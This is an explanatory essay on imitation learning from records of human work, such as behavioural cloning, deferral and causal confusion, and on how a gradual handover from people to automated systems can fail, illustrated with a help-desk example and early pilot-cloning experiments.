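# Learning from records of human work until the human is no longer needed: how the handover works and where it fails

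## What it means to learn a job from records of people doing it

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recorded examples of someone doing it, without anyone writing out the rules or scoring its attempts. Engineers have used it to steer cars and drones, according to the 2019 survey *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation*. Office work has since become a target too, because office software can record what people do with it.

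The method suggests a way to automate a job gradually. A system trained on records of the work handles the cases it can and passes the rest to the people who used to do all the work. The system is then trained on how they handled those cases, which leaves them with less work after each round. In 2017 the research organisation Ought sketched this approach in *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace*, for conversation software that works on notes it shares with people. Ought hoped to "gracefully scale the system over time from fully crowdsourced to fully automated". According to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), Meta's chief technology officer described a similar loop to his staff in April 2026, but in his version people stay on to direct and review the software.

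### The terms, on one help desk

For example, an online shop's help desk might receive 1,000 requests a day, with people answering all of them at first. One customer writes that a parcel has not come. An employee opens the order, sees that the courier marked the parcel as delivered, notices that the delivery address is out of date, orders a replacement and writes an apology. If the help desk's software saves each screen she sees and what she does on it, the result is a *trace*, a step-by-step record of what a person saw and did during a task. The employee is the *demonstrator*.

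Santana (2025), in the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes a trace as $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T, a_T)$, where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action the person took in it. If the average request takes eight steps, the help desk produces 8,000 situation–action pairs a day. Ruvini and Dony use the word more narrowly in *Learning Users’ Habits to Automate Repetitive Tasks*, where a trace is only a history of the user's actions and the "situation" is the last few of those actions.

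A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation $s$, or a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each possible action $a$. The employee also has a policy, in the sense that she handles similar requests in similar ways, but nobody can write it down. Santana treats it as an oracle, meaning that we can observe what she does or ask what she would do, without knowing how she decides. Imitation learning means training a policy to act as the demonstrator did.

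The simplest form is *behavioural cloning*, which treats the problem as ordinary prediction. For each situation $s$ in the record, the training program computes the policy's probabilities and assigns a penalty of $-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, where $a$ is the action the person took. If the employee ordered a replacement and the policy gave that action a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If the probability was 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. The program then adjusts the policy's parameters in small steps to reduce the average penalty over all the pairs. The employee's choice therefore counts as the right answer even when it was a poor one, and a different reply that would have served the customer just as well counts as an error. According to Santana, cloning assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally and that the record alone is enough to infer the correct action for a situation.

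### Other ways to get a machine to do the same job

An employee could also teach the system by reading two finished replies and marking the better one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used both kinds of teaching, in separate stages, to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors from a team of 40 first wrote the responses they would want to see for about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used the predicted ranking as a score and trained the first model to raise it on about 31,000 prompts for which no person had supplied an answer. A ranking can favour a reply that none of the contractors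 would have written. It also omits what a trace is meant to record, the steps a person would have taken to reach a good reply.

That last stage is a case of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error from a score for the outcome. On the help desk, the score might depend on whether the customer writes again about the same problem within a week. The system would try replies and learn to favour those that score well, without needing an employee's example. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* distinguishes imitation learning by the absence of such a score. Behavioural cloning can run entirely on saved records, whereas reinforcement learning needs a great deal of trial and error, which Santana notes can be risky on physical machines and expensive in simulation. On a help desk, the early errors would affect customers unless the shop first built realistic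 simulated customers for the system to practise on.

Older software for the same job ran on hand-written rules. Eliza, a conversation program from the 1960s, matched patterns in what the user typed and produced a response for each. A rule for the help desk would be "if the message contains the word *password*, send the reset link". Someone has to foresee every case and write it out in advance. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on teaching computers by example, Lieberman recalls being shocked as a beginner that conventional programming requires this.

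A macro can be recorded instead of written. The user performs the steps once, and the computer plays them back. Lieberman calls macros brittle because they repeat exactly the recorded steps and stop working if the smallest detail of the context changes. A macro made from the parcel case would order a replacement for that one customer every time it ran. *Programming by example*, also known as programming by demonstration and the subject of Lieberman's book, tries to generalise from the recording. Ruvini and Dony built an assistant that does this for programmers. It runs in the background and learns which repeated sequences to offer and when to offer them; when the latest actions match no learned situation, it offers nothing. In one example, it watches a user save the same piece of code from two classes of shapes, with other work in between, and offers to do so for every class in the group.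 This is close to imitation learning. The main difference is scale. The assistant learns one person's repeated sequences, while a policy trained on a whole help desk has to give an action even when a request matches no repeated sequence.

### How the work changes hands

Suppose the shop trains a system on a few months of traces, and the system can then handle 300 of the 1,000 daily requests, mostly parcel tracking and forgotten passwords. Its *coverage*, the share of cases it completes without a person, is 30%. The *human share* is the other 70%. *Deferral* is when the system passes a request to an employee instead of acting. The employees' work on the 700 deferred requests produces new traces, the shop trains the system again, and coverage may rise to 45%, then 60%. The *handover* is the whole process in which coverage rises and people stop doing the work.

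Unlike the first traces, the new ones come only from requests the system could not handle, so they are mostly harder cases. Nobody records how a person would answer the easy ones anymore, unless the shop deliberately sends a few back to people.

A system that abstains when it is unsure, a design called selective prediction, handles fewer cases but makes fewer errors on those it keeps. *MPD$^2$-Router* (2026), a paper on glaucoma screening, adds that a clinic also has to decide whether the human who receives the case is likely to do better. Work on *learning to defer* builds that comparison into the training. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), early steps in this work included a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, which framed deferral as a way to improve the joint accuracy and fairness of human and machine, and a 2020 paper by Mozannar and Sontag, which had the system learn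 its predictions and its rule for passing cases on as a single problem.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, wrote the division of labour as an optimisation. Let $S$ be the requests that go to the system alone and $T$ those that go to people. Let $g(x)$ be the system's error on request $x$, and $f(x, k)$ the people's error on it when they spend $k$ units of effort. With a total of $B$ units of human effort to give out, the planner chooses the split and the effort $k_x$ on each request so as to minimise

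$$\sum_{x \in S} g(x) + \sum_{x \in T} f(x, k_x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x \in T} k_x \le B.$$

Every request the system takes frees human effort for the remaining requests. Full automation is the special case in which $S$ contains every request, and whether it gives the lowest total depends on the values of the two error functions on each request.

Published designs differ in how they shift work from people to the system. Santana describes a training loop called DAgger (dataset aggregation), which is meant to counter the tendency of a copy's small errors to accumulate. In each round the learner acts, the expert marks the correct action for every situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. The expert also takes some of the actions, each with probability $\zeta^k$ in round $k$, where $\zeta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer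 picks. With $\zeta = 0.5$, the expert takes half the actions in round one, an eighth in round three and about one in a thousand by round ten. This share falls on schedule regardless of how well the learner performs, but the expert still has to label every situation in every round.

*Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Mazzoni, Pellungrini and Guidotti, 2024) bases the handover on the model's track record. In its design, called BRIDGET, a person first makes all the decisions while a model learns from them and occasionally questions one. The model takes over only after it has seen a set number of cases, its recent accuracy has passed a threshold, and the person agrees. Accuracy here means agreement with the person's final decisions. After the handover, the model refers a case to the person whenever its confidence, weighted by its recent accuracy on decisions of that kind,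 is too low. It also refers some confident cases at random, to guard against people trusting it too much. The paper presents the algorithm and leaves testing to future work.

Airbnb has run part of the cycle on a real help desk. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 40 support workers serving customers in the United States record their judgments as they worked. A language model drafted two replies to each message. The worker marked the better one, noted whether they used it and why, scored the help documents behind it, and flagged any missing document. The workers did this for more than 5,000 cases, at about 11 a day each. Their notes went back into training, and the time between model updates fell from three months to weeks. Workers' use of the suggested replies rose by 4.5% over the baseline. Most of this is learning from ratings and corrections, with little that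 resembles a full trace. A person still answered every customer, so coverage in the sense used here stayed at zero. The pilot is evidence about how quickly a working help desk's records can be used to update a model, but it leaves open whether the model then takes over the work.

### The argument in five premises

The hope that the human share will shrink to nothing, with no abrupt change along the way, rests on five claims.

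1. The record contains what the work requires. Whatever an employee relies on to answer a request, the saved screens and actions show it, or show enough of it for a system to learn from.
2. A system that matches the record will do as well when it acts alone. If its choices agree closely with the employees' choices in the traces, its own handling of live requests will be about as good as theirs.
3. The system can tell when it should ask. It picks out the requests it would get wrong before it acts on them, and defers those.
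4. Coverage therefore rises steadily with no loss of quality. Each batch of deferred requests supplies the examples that the last round of training lacked.
5. People can take the work back if something goes wrong.

Premise 4 depends on the first three and assumes that the system learns to handle the leftover requests faster than new kinds of request turn up. Premise 5 is about the people and works as insurance. A manager who doubts premise 2 or 3 may still go ahead if a mistake would mean one bad week for the shop.

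### What "smooth" could mean

People who call such a handover smooth or graceful may mean any of three properties, and a handover can have one without the others.

*Steady coverage* means that the human share of the work falls gradually. If the automated share of a help desk's work rises from 0% to 10% to 20% over successive quarters, staff and managers have time to adjust. If it stays at 15% for two years and then jumps to 80% with a new model, they do not, even if every customer is satisfied.

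*Steady quality* means that customers get answers at least as good as before at every stage. An average can hide a decline for some customers. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 daily requests are routine and 50 are reports of fraud, and that people get 3% of each kind wrong, which makes 30 errors a day. A system that takes over everything and gets 2% of the routine requests and 22% of the fraud reports wrong also makes 30 errors a day, but customers who report fraud are about seven times as likely to get a wrong answer. Quality can also peak before coverage does. Raghu and colleagues studied the grading of retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. Doctors working alone had an error rate of roughly 5.5%, and an algorithm grading every image had 4%. The best split between the two reached about 3.5%, partly because doctors could put the effort they saved on easy images into the others. A clinic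 that went from that split to full coverage would have made more errors.

A *reversible* handover is one that people can undo. Mazzoni and colleagues build this into BRIDGET, which notifies the person if the model has had to call them back too many times or its recent accuracy drops below a threshold. The person can then choose to take command again. On the help desk, 1,000 requests a day would then go back to employees, and the shop would need to still employ enough people who know how to answer them.

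## What a record of human work contains and what it leaves out

Premise 1 is that a saved record of the work contains what the work requires. One argument for it is that people often have *tacit* skills, meaning they can do things they cannot explain. An experienced help-desk employee who is asked how she spots fraudulent refund requests may name two or three signs, such as a new account or an odd delivery address. Her decisions probably also depend on signs she cannot list. A programmer who writes rules from her answer gets only the signs she named, but a system trained on thousands of her decisions can pick up the others too, because they affected what she did. In the early 1990s, researchers who trained programs on logs of pilots flying a simulator had this advantage in mind.

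Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same case for office work in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*. They write that most of this work goes undocumented, so the expertise in it stays tacit. A recording at least preserves what people did.

The argument only covers skill that shows up in the record. If the employee recognises fraud from a caller's voice and the software saves only her screen, more screen recordings will not help much. So it matters a lot what the recorder saves, especially whether it saves anything that happens between the customer's question and the employee's answer.

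### Recording the steps between question and answer

Andreas Stuhlmüller, who wrote Ought's 2017 proposal, thought that conversation software was learning from the wrong record. Most of it learned from transcripts, by predicting the next message from the conversation so far. But before replying to a patient, a doctor may weigh two diagnoses, look up a drug and decide to ask about recent travel, and the transcript contains only the question about travel. A learner has to infer the rest from what the patient said and what the doctor asked, and Stuhlmüller doubted that this was possible outside very narrow subjects.

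His alternative, DALCA (Dialog Automation by Learning Cognitive Actions), makes the intermediate work recordable. The system keeps a *workspace*, an outline of notes in ordinary language about the person, the relevant considerations and questions to ask later. The workspace starts empty, and the program then repeats a short loop.

1. A learned function $f$ reads the workspace $w$ and outputs one next action, $a = f(w)$.
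2. If the action is an edit (adding, changing, moving or deleting a note), the program makes the edit and goes back to step 1.
3. If the action is WAIT, the program pauses until someone or something else changes the workspace.

Sending a message is also an edit. Most edits never reach Alice, but a note that begins with "@alice" goes to her, and her reply appears underneath as a new note.

On the help desk, the complaint about the missing parcel would be the first note. The function might add "check the delivery address", and a lookup tool would fill in the address. If the function then output WAIT, an employee could write "she moved in March, this is the old flat" under the address. The function would read the changed notes and add a message offering the customer a replacement. The employee would have supplied only one fact, whereas with software that only predicts replies, she would have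 had to write the whole reply.

This is why it helps to record steps as well as replies. Each edit is a training example that pairs the workspace with the next action, so a conversation with six replies and sixty edits yields sixty examples, each with a much smaller gap to bridge. Stuhlmüller proposed training a model to predict the next action, as in behavioural cloning, and perhaps improving it later with reinforcement learning.

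It is also the basis of his claim about a gradual handover. He suspected that several people editing one workspace could hold a useful conversation without any machine learning. If they could, a service might start with people making every edit, then hand edits over to the system as it learned to make them, until the service was fully automated. The post reports no experiment.

DALCA needs records of people working on such outlines, which nobody had, although transcripts already existed in large numbers. Stuhlmüller planned to get the records by paying a crowd through a market. WAIT is only useful if the function outputs it at the right moments. He set that problem aside, noting that systems do not detect when a task exceeds their abilities, so DALCA relies on premise 3 without supporting it. The proposal is also in tension with the argument from tacit skill, because people write down the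 considerations they can put into words. A workspace therefore captures deliberate reasoning well but may miss the half-noticed signs that make an experienced employee good.

Ought went on to study how to break hard questions into small pieces for separate people to answer. In a July 2018 progress update, Ought reported two software prototypes but only informal experiments with a single user, and the web version had no automation. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) restates the case for steps more generally. Nobody can train a system on the outcomes of thirty-year forecasts, so people have to judge whether each step is sound. The essay also says that a system trained as a whole on one overall score can almost always beat a system of separately meaningful steps on that score, as happened in image recognition and language processing. Records of steps may therefore matter most where outcomes are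 slow to arrive or where someone needs to inspect the reasoning.

### An attempt to predict careful judgment

Ought also worked with researchers at Oxford on a more basic question, whether a system can learn to predict what a person will conclude after thinking hard. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) separates fast judgments, which take about 30 seconds or less, from slow ones that need reasoning, research or discussion. Machines were already good at imitating many fast judgments, but a single slow judgment can take someone hours. The researchers hoped to train a system on a few slow judgments and many fast ones, on the theory that a quick guess is often a rough version of the considered answer. Ought's project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, describes the longer-term aim as systems that recognise an unfamiliar case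 and act conservatively, for example by asking a person.

People made judgments in two tasks. In the first, they judged comparisons that call for rough estimation (Fermi estimation), such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They could not look anything up. In the second, they judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists, taken from the fact-checking site Politifact, were true. They could search the web for this task. Each person gave a probability three times. In the estimation task, they answered after 15 seconds, then could revise the answer during another 60 seconds and again during a final 180. The fact-checking task allowed 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

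Volunteers recruited through social media gave 18,577 judgments on 2,379 estimation questions and 7,974 judgments on 1,769 political statements. The median volunteer answered only five questions in each task. For each slow judgment that the researchers held back, an algorithm had to predict the probability the person had given. The score was the mean squared error, so lower is better. These are the results with all the other slow judgments available for training:

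| Method | Estimation | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Neural network with learned profiles of people and questions | 0.136 | 0.130 |
| Answers of the most similar people (nearest neighbours) | 0.115 | 0.127 |
| Matrix factorisation, a standard method for film recommendations | 0.102 | 0.124 |
| Linear regression on everyone's answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.123 |
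| Average human answer, given whether the statement is true | 0.111 | 0.112 |

The best method, linear regression, ignored the wording of the question and the identity of the person. On the estimation questions, its typical miss (the square root of the error) was about 31 percentage points, compared with 37 for a program that always predicted 50%. On the political statements it was barely better than that program, at 35 points compared with 37.

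The method in the last row had access to the truth, so it serves as a reference point. It did better than any other method on the political statements, and the researchers took this as a sign that a stronger language model would help, but most of the error remained. A system that copies people has to predict what a particular person will answer, which is different from knowing the right answer.

The researchers hid the slow judgments for 97% of the question–person pairs, to imitate a project that could collect only a few. The regression's error on the estimation questions rose only from 0.098 to 0.114. But fast and slow answers differed less than the researchers had expected, so the fast answers may have worked as a substitute only because the extra minutes made so little difference.

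Evans and colleagues said their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground. The gap between fast and slow answers was small, and they could not distinguish differences between people from noise or rule out that the best two-thirds of the volunteers were equally accurate. The questions did vary in difficulty, but with fewer than 2,500 per task, the algorithms could not learn to identify the hard ones from their text. According to Ought's update, two of the researchers then tried the predictions by hand and did about as well as the simple models, which suggests that the data held few patterns to find. The project took a lot of labour for little scientific gain, including about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time, according to the same update.

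The study is weak evidence for or against premise 1. The volunteers' record of each question contained three numbers, but not the searches they ran, the pages they read or the estimates they multiplied together. The researchers suggested recording the individual steps of deliberation next time. Today's language models would also start with far more knowledge of the subject matter than any of the methods in the table.

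### What the recorder does not see

Richer records still have gaps. The simplest is information that the person had and the recorder did not. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) works through a small example in which a driver reacts to car horns and the recording contains only images. Whether a horn sounds depends on three yes-or-no facts about the surrounding traffic, $F$, $B$ and $S$:

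$$H = F \oplus B \oplus S,$$

where $\oplus$ means that $H$ is 1 when an odd number of the three are 1. The driver's action is always equal to $H$, and she scores 1. If the images show all three facts, a learner can work out $H$ and copy her perfectly without ever hearing a horn. If they show only $F$ and $B$, no policy scores better than 0.5, because the missing fact reverses the right answer half the time. A larger number of recordings makes no difference.

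A gap in the record is harmless when something else in the record carries the same information. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a general test. The designer draws a diagram of what influences what and marks which parts the learner can see, and the test determines whether the diagram and the demonstrations are enough to imitate the expert. If they aren't, the actual numbers in the recordings may still make imitation possible. On a help desk, the difficulty would be drawing the diagram, because someone would have to know that employees hear about a flooded courier depot from a colleague at the next desk.

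When a record omits the reason for an action, a learner may still copy the action. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a person who moves an arm around an obstacle that the robot's sensors do not detect. The robot learns the detour and keeps making it when there is nothing in the way. Similarly, if an employee refunded every order from one warehouse during a strike and the record doesn't mention the strike, the learner could keep refunding those orders after it ends.

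The record also omits reasons. Jiang and colleagues point out that a trace shows the steps someone took but does not directly reveal the goals behind them. The employee may have ordered a replacement because the parcel was cheap, because the customer had been loyal for years, or because her manager had asked for fewer complaints that week. All three reasons leave the same clicks, but each implies a different action for the next customer.

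Records of expert work also contain few examples of the situations that experts avoid. A good driver rarely skids on a wet road, so her recordings show little about how to recover. An experienced employee may phone an angry customer early, and the record then lacks the long disputes that a less careful system would get into. Experts can't always demonstrate these situations safely. A record of successful work is therefore thin on the situations where a newly trained system, like any beginner, most needs guidance.

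### Cues that accompany an action without causing it

A record can also contain too much. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A car's dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Suppose two systems learn to drive from the same recordings, but the dashboard is masked out of the second system's images. In the recordings, the light is on during almost every moment of braking except the first, so the first system can predict braking very well by watching the light. On the road it brakes only when the light is already on, and because nobody has pressed the pedal, the light stays off and the car does not stop. The second system has only the road to go by, so it learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well. The paper calls the first system's error causal misidentification, but *causal confusion* is the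 more common name.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the same case in terms of hidden information. The hazard on the road causes both the braking and the light. If the learner does not register the hazard, the light is its best predictor of braking. The same problem can occur in help-desk software. An order's status may change to "replacement pending" when an employee approves a replacement, and she then completes several more screens of paperwork. A system that learns to process replacements only when it sees that status will never start one, because the status appears only after approval.

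De Haan and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding the expert's previous action to the learner's input in a simulated car that has to climb a hill, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari video games. For the games, they printed a small symbol for the last action in the corner of the picture. All the policies predicted the expert's actions with almost no error on recordings they had not trained on. When they acted alone, the policies that did not see the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to catch up or failed completely. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action predicted the expert more accurately than the other policy but played worse.

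The same pattern appears in another team's results from a realistic driving game. The version that could see the car's recent path predicted the human driver better than the version that could not (an error score of 0.834 against 0.989), but it had about 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and needed more than twice as many interventions. The collision counts varied widely, so the exact ratio means little, but the other driving measures were also worse for the version that saw the recent path.

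A related failure is the *copycat* policy, which repeats whatever the person did last. In a log with 100 steps at a steady speed followed by ten steps of braking, a policy that copies the previous action is wrong only once, when the driver starts to brake. It is about 99% accurate but has learned nothing about when to brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) suggests that the problem appears when actions change slowly and the learner can recover the last one from its input. It proposes training the policy so that its internal summary of the past keeps only as much information about the previous action as it needs. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) still lists the problem as a significant challenge for driving software and gives simpler remedies, such as hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples.

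De Haan and colleagues' own remedy is more general. They divide the situation $X$ into $n$ factors, each of which either influenced the expert or did not. That gives $2^n$ possible explanations of the expert's behaviour, or just over a million for 20 factors. One network learns a policy for all of them at once. In each training example a random mask $G$ hides some of the factors, and the network receives the mask as well:

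$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\; G]).$$

To find out which mask is right, the program can then let a mixture of the candidate policies act, collect the situations in which they disagree most, and ask the expert what she would do there. This took far fewer questions than DAgger, in which the expert labels every situation the learner reaches. If no expert is available, the program can try the candidates in the real task and keep those that score best.

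Both options need something that a saved record cannot provide, either an expert who answers new questions or a score for outcomes. De Haan and colleagues note that, in general, causes cannot be worked out from passive observation alone. This is a serious problem for premise 1 in its plain form, because a record may include everything the employee relied on without revealing which parts of it she used. Saving more of her screen can make the copy worse.

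During a gradual handover, people still decide the cases the system defers, which provides new human judgments. This helps only if the system defers the cases it is confused about. A system that has mistaken the brake light for the reason to brake may be quite confident, and so would not defer those cases.

### Screen recordings of office work

By 2026, researchers were working with recordings of ordinary computer use, the kind of data Meta planned to collect from its employees. These recordings are long lists of screenshots, clicks and key presses. Jiang and colleagues tried to turn such lists into readable accounts of the work. They used 38 recorded sessions, totaling 42.8 hours, in which people carried out 15 assigned tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. An average session lasted 68 minutes and contained about 1,300 events.

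Task Model Induction has three stages, all run by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. First, the model compares the screenshots before and after each event and describes what the event did, so that a click at certain coordinates becomes "bring the Codex app to the foreground". It then groups these descriptions into larger activities. Second, it sorts the activities into tasks, because people switch between tasks and the record doesn't label where each one ends. Third, it writes two accounts of each task, one as a tree of goals and sub-goals and the other as a procedure made of sequences and repetitions. The two accounts often divide the same work differently, so a final step reconciles them.

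The method sorted the work well, but its written procedures were less reliable. To test the sorting, the researchers cut up the sessions and shuffled the pieces to imitate a person switching between 2 and 15 tasks. The method's grouping agreed with the true one at 0.974, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In the headline result for the procedures, a second AI model, GPT-5.5, judged 74.9% of the written steps to be faithful descriptions of the recording, against 30.3% for the strongest earlier method, which summarises a recording as a single workflow. When Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge, the method's lead was much smaller, at 87.8% against 68.6%. Three further runs of the whole process averaged about 69% with GPT-5.5 as judge. GPT-5.5 also judged that roughly a quarter of the steps included some detail that was not in the recording.

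People corrected mistakes in 89% of the sessions and searched for something in 87%. The written steps for those stretches were accurate about 67% of the time, compared with 80% for straightforward stretches. Some failures came from the recording itself, because the screen recorder's set-up operations and people's private browsing sometimes ended up as separate tasks.

The most important thing the method did not recover is decisions. A general description of a procedure needs sequence (do this, then that), repetition (repeat until done) and choice (if this, do that, otherwise do something else). Jiang and colleagues left out choice on purpose, because a recording shows the option the person took and usually not the ones she rejected. A trace of the parcel case shows the replacement, but not that she would have asked the courier for proof of delivery first if the order had been worth five times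 as much. A help desk with thousands of traces can partly make up for this by comparing how employees treated cheap and expensive orders, if the price was on the screen and both kinds came up often enough.

The researchers also checked whether the accounts were useful. For each of 20 families of tasks, they wrote up one successful demonstration as instructions and gave them to a small AI model, GPT-5 mini, which then attempted other tasks in that family. It completed 18.6% of them, compared with 14.3% for the best alternative way of using the demonstration and 8.6% with no instructions. The advertised gain of 30% is relative to the best alternative, and the model still failed more than four tasks in five. With instructions written by human experts, it completed 10.0%, fewer than with the recordings. This fits the idea that people leave things out when they describe their work, although one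 benchmark and one small model are weak evidence for it.

### Using traces to rebuild the software

*Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,570 recordings of people completing tasks in phone apps as evidence of how the apps behave. It builds working copies of 50 apps, in which a model practises by reinforcement learning. Real apps are poor places to practise because they are hard to reset and a wrong tap can place an order. This use requires less of the recordings than training a system to repeat what people did.

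Each recording shows one successful path from one starting point, so the builders have to decide what lies off that path. If one recording shows a home screen for Xi'an and another shows one for Beijing, these could be two pages or one page with a different city selected. The method merges all the recordings of an app into a single description before writing the code. If the recordings conflict and nothing in them explains why, it leaves that behaviour out. Buttons that no recording explains appear in the copy but do nothing.

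The finished copy then has to reproduce the recordings step by step. In one real app, tapping "disable quick pay" opens a confirmation box, but a copy built by a rival method switched the setting off immediately. That copy would have passed a check of the final setting, and a model trained in it would have learned the wrong behaviour. Of 200 recorded workflows in ten apps, 91.1% passed all the checks in Trace2World's copies, compared with 59.8% in the best competing method's copies. An AI reviewer did the checking, and people who rechecked a sample without seeing its verdicts agreed with it 90.2% of the time.

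Practice in the copies raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, from 40.9% to 61.1% on the team's own benchmark and by 16.3 percentage points on 100 tasks on real phones. At an earlier stage of training, the team compared copies checked against the recordings with copies the builder tested without them. The model improved about as much in simulation with either kind, but on real phones it gained 15.7 points with the copies checked against the recordings and 9.7 points with the others.

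This avoids several of the gaps described above. The model does not need a record of why a person tapped a button or what else she considered, since it can try the alternatives and see which ones complete the task. The method does require a result that can be checked, which is true of an app order but mostly not of a tactful reply to an angry customer. It is also limited to what somebody recorded. When the team increased the recordings for ten apps from 100 to 290, the number of routes that the copies supported grew from 270 to 512, so nearly three times as many recordings produced a little less than twice as many routes.

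## Why a good copy can fail when it acts alone

Premise 2 is that a system whose choices match the record will do about as well when it acts alone. De Haan and colleagues found exceptions, such as the Pong policy that predicted the expert more accurately but played worse, in which the policies had learned to follow a misleading cue. Even a copy that follows the right cues can have a more general problem. Its own actions determine which situation it faces next, but the record contains only the situations the demonstrator's actions led to. A test on saved records therefore leaves out the situations the system will create for itself.

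Engineers ran into this decades ago, when they first tried to copy people's skill at controlling machines.

### Pole balancing and the simulated Cessna

One early task was to keep a pole upright on a small cart by pushing the cart left and right along a short track. Donaldson (1960), Widrow and Smith (1964) and Chambers and Michie (1969) had machines learn it from people. Pole balancing suits imitation because people can learn it without being able to explain how they do it.

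Bratko's *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* describes an experiment that shows how large this gap can be. Eight students learned to control a simulated pole and cart by watching four bars on a screen, without knowing what the bars stood for. Two students who had succeeded at least once then spent about a week trying to write their method down as a program. They produced many versions, typically about 30 lines long, and none of them completed the task. Control theory solves it in one line, with a weighted sum of the four numbers the bars represented. One of the two students later gave a learning program two ten-second recordings of his own balancing, and it produced several controllers that worked. By then he knew what he was controlling and could watch an animated picture of it, so the comparison somewhat favours the recordings.

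However, the working controllers were not close copies. The one Bratko examined reversed the direction of its push about five times as often as the student did, and its movements looked more like the one-line formula's than the student's.

The best-known early experiment with pilots is *Learning to Fly* (1992), by Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie, which Bain and Sammut describe in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (2001). Three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times on the same route. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, flew straight, turned right, turned left, lined up with the runway and landed. Whenever a pilot moved a control, the simulator saved 20 values, including airspeed, height, compass heading and the positions of the controls. A flight could produce 1,000 of these records, and the whole set held about 90,000. Because people take at least a second to react to something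 sudden, the program paired each action with the state of the aircraft a little earlier.

The researchers then used a program called C4.5 to turn the logs into decision trees. A decision tree is a series of nested questions, such as "is the airspeed above zero?", that ends in an action. C4.5 picks the questions that best separate the recorded actions. Pilots flew the same route in different ways, some holding their height with the throttle and others with the elevators, so the researchers kept each pilot's data separate. They also divided the flight into seven stages and built four trees for each stage, one per control, for a total of 28 trees per pilot. One pilot's elevator tree for take-off was very short. The tree kept the stick level if the nose had risen past a reading of 4, and pulled back hard if the aircraft was moving and the nose was still low.

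The logs were noisy, so the researchers cut branches off each tree until it could no longer control the aircraft, and kept the smallest version that still could. This meant they chose the trees partly by how well they flew. They combined the finished trees into an autopilot, with hand-written code deciding when to move from one stage to the next. It flew the whole route, including the landing, and did so very smoothly because cutting the branches had removed many of the pilot's slips.

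Bain and Sammut write that these cloned autopilots could fail entirely in a situation outside the range of their training data, and that changes in the starting conditions or disturbances in the air could upset them. They blame the form of the rules. Each tree maps a state to an action but does not record what the action is for, so it offers no other way to reach the runway when the usual one is unavailable. The trees were also hard to inspect, and the landing rules alone took up 8,542 lines of code. Bratko, summarizing the field, writes that researchers had produced successful clones of people balancing poles, flying aircraft, operating cranes and running a metal-cutting process. But they could not be confident that a given set of recordings would yield a working clone, and the clones coped badly when the task changed.

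Several remedies added something the recordings lacked. For his 1995 method, CHURPS, Stirling asked the expert to rate from 0 to 1 how strongly each control affects each goal. His program used the ratings to generate plans for many situations, including control failures. The resulting controllers were smoother and more robust but needed much more help from the expert. Bain and Sammut's GRAIL learns separately what the pilot is aiming for and what each control does. It learned takeoff from one flight instead of thirty, in 65 lines of code instead of 221, but had not yet managed to land. Camacho's *Inducing Models of Human Control Skills* (1998) reported considerably more robust controllers from a model in which the operator makes a series of small corrections. Camacho and Brazdil built on the same model in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*. They describe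 it as closed-loop, meaning that it keeps responding to the results of its own actions.

### How one mistake leads to another

A copy acting alone can suffer from *compounding error*, in which one mistake makes the next more likely. This is a consequence of distribution shift, in which a system meets situations that differ from those in its training records. If a cloned pilot starts its turn slightly too late, the aircraft ends up to one side of the line that the human pilots always flew. The tree then has to choose an action for a position that none of them was ever in, so its next choice is more likely to be wrong and take the aircraft further from the line. Similarly, if a help-desk system opens the order of another customer with the same surname, every later screen shows the wrong order, and the traces contain few examples of an employee recovering from that mistake.

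Some simple numbers show how much it can matter. Assume that the system makes a mistake on 1% of steps while it is in situations like those in the record. In the best case something corrects each mistake at once, and a 100-step task contains one wrong step on average. In the worst case the system never recovers, and every step after the first mistake is also wrong. Step $t$ is then right only if all the steps up to and including it were right, so the expected number of wrong steps is

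$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 37.$$

| Length of task | Wrong steps if each mistake is corrected at once | Wrong steps with no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 steps | 1 | 37 |
| 200 steps | 2 | 114 |

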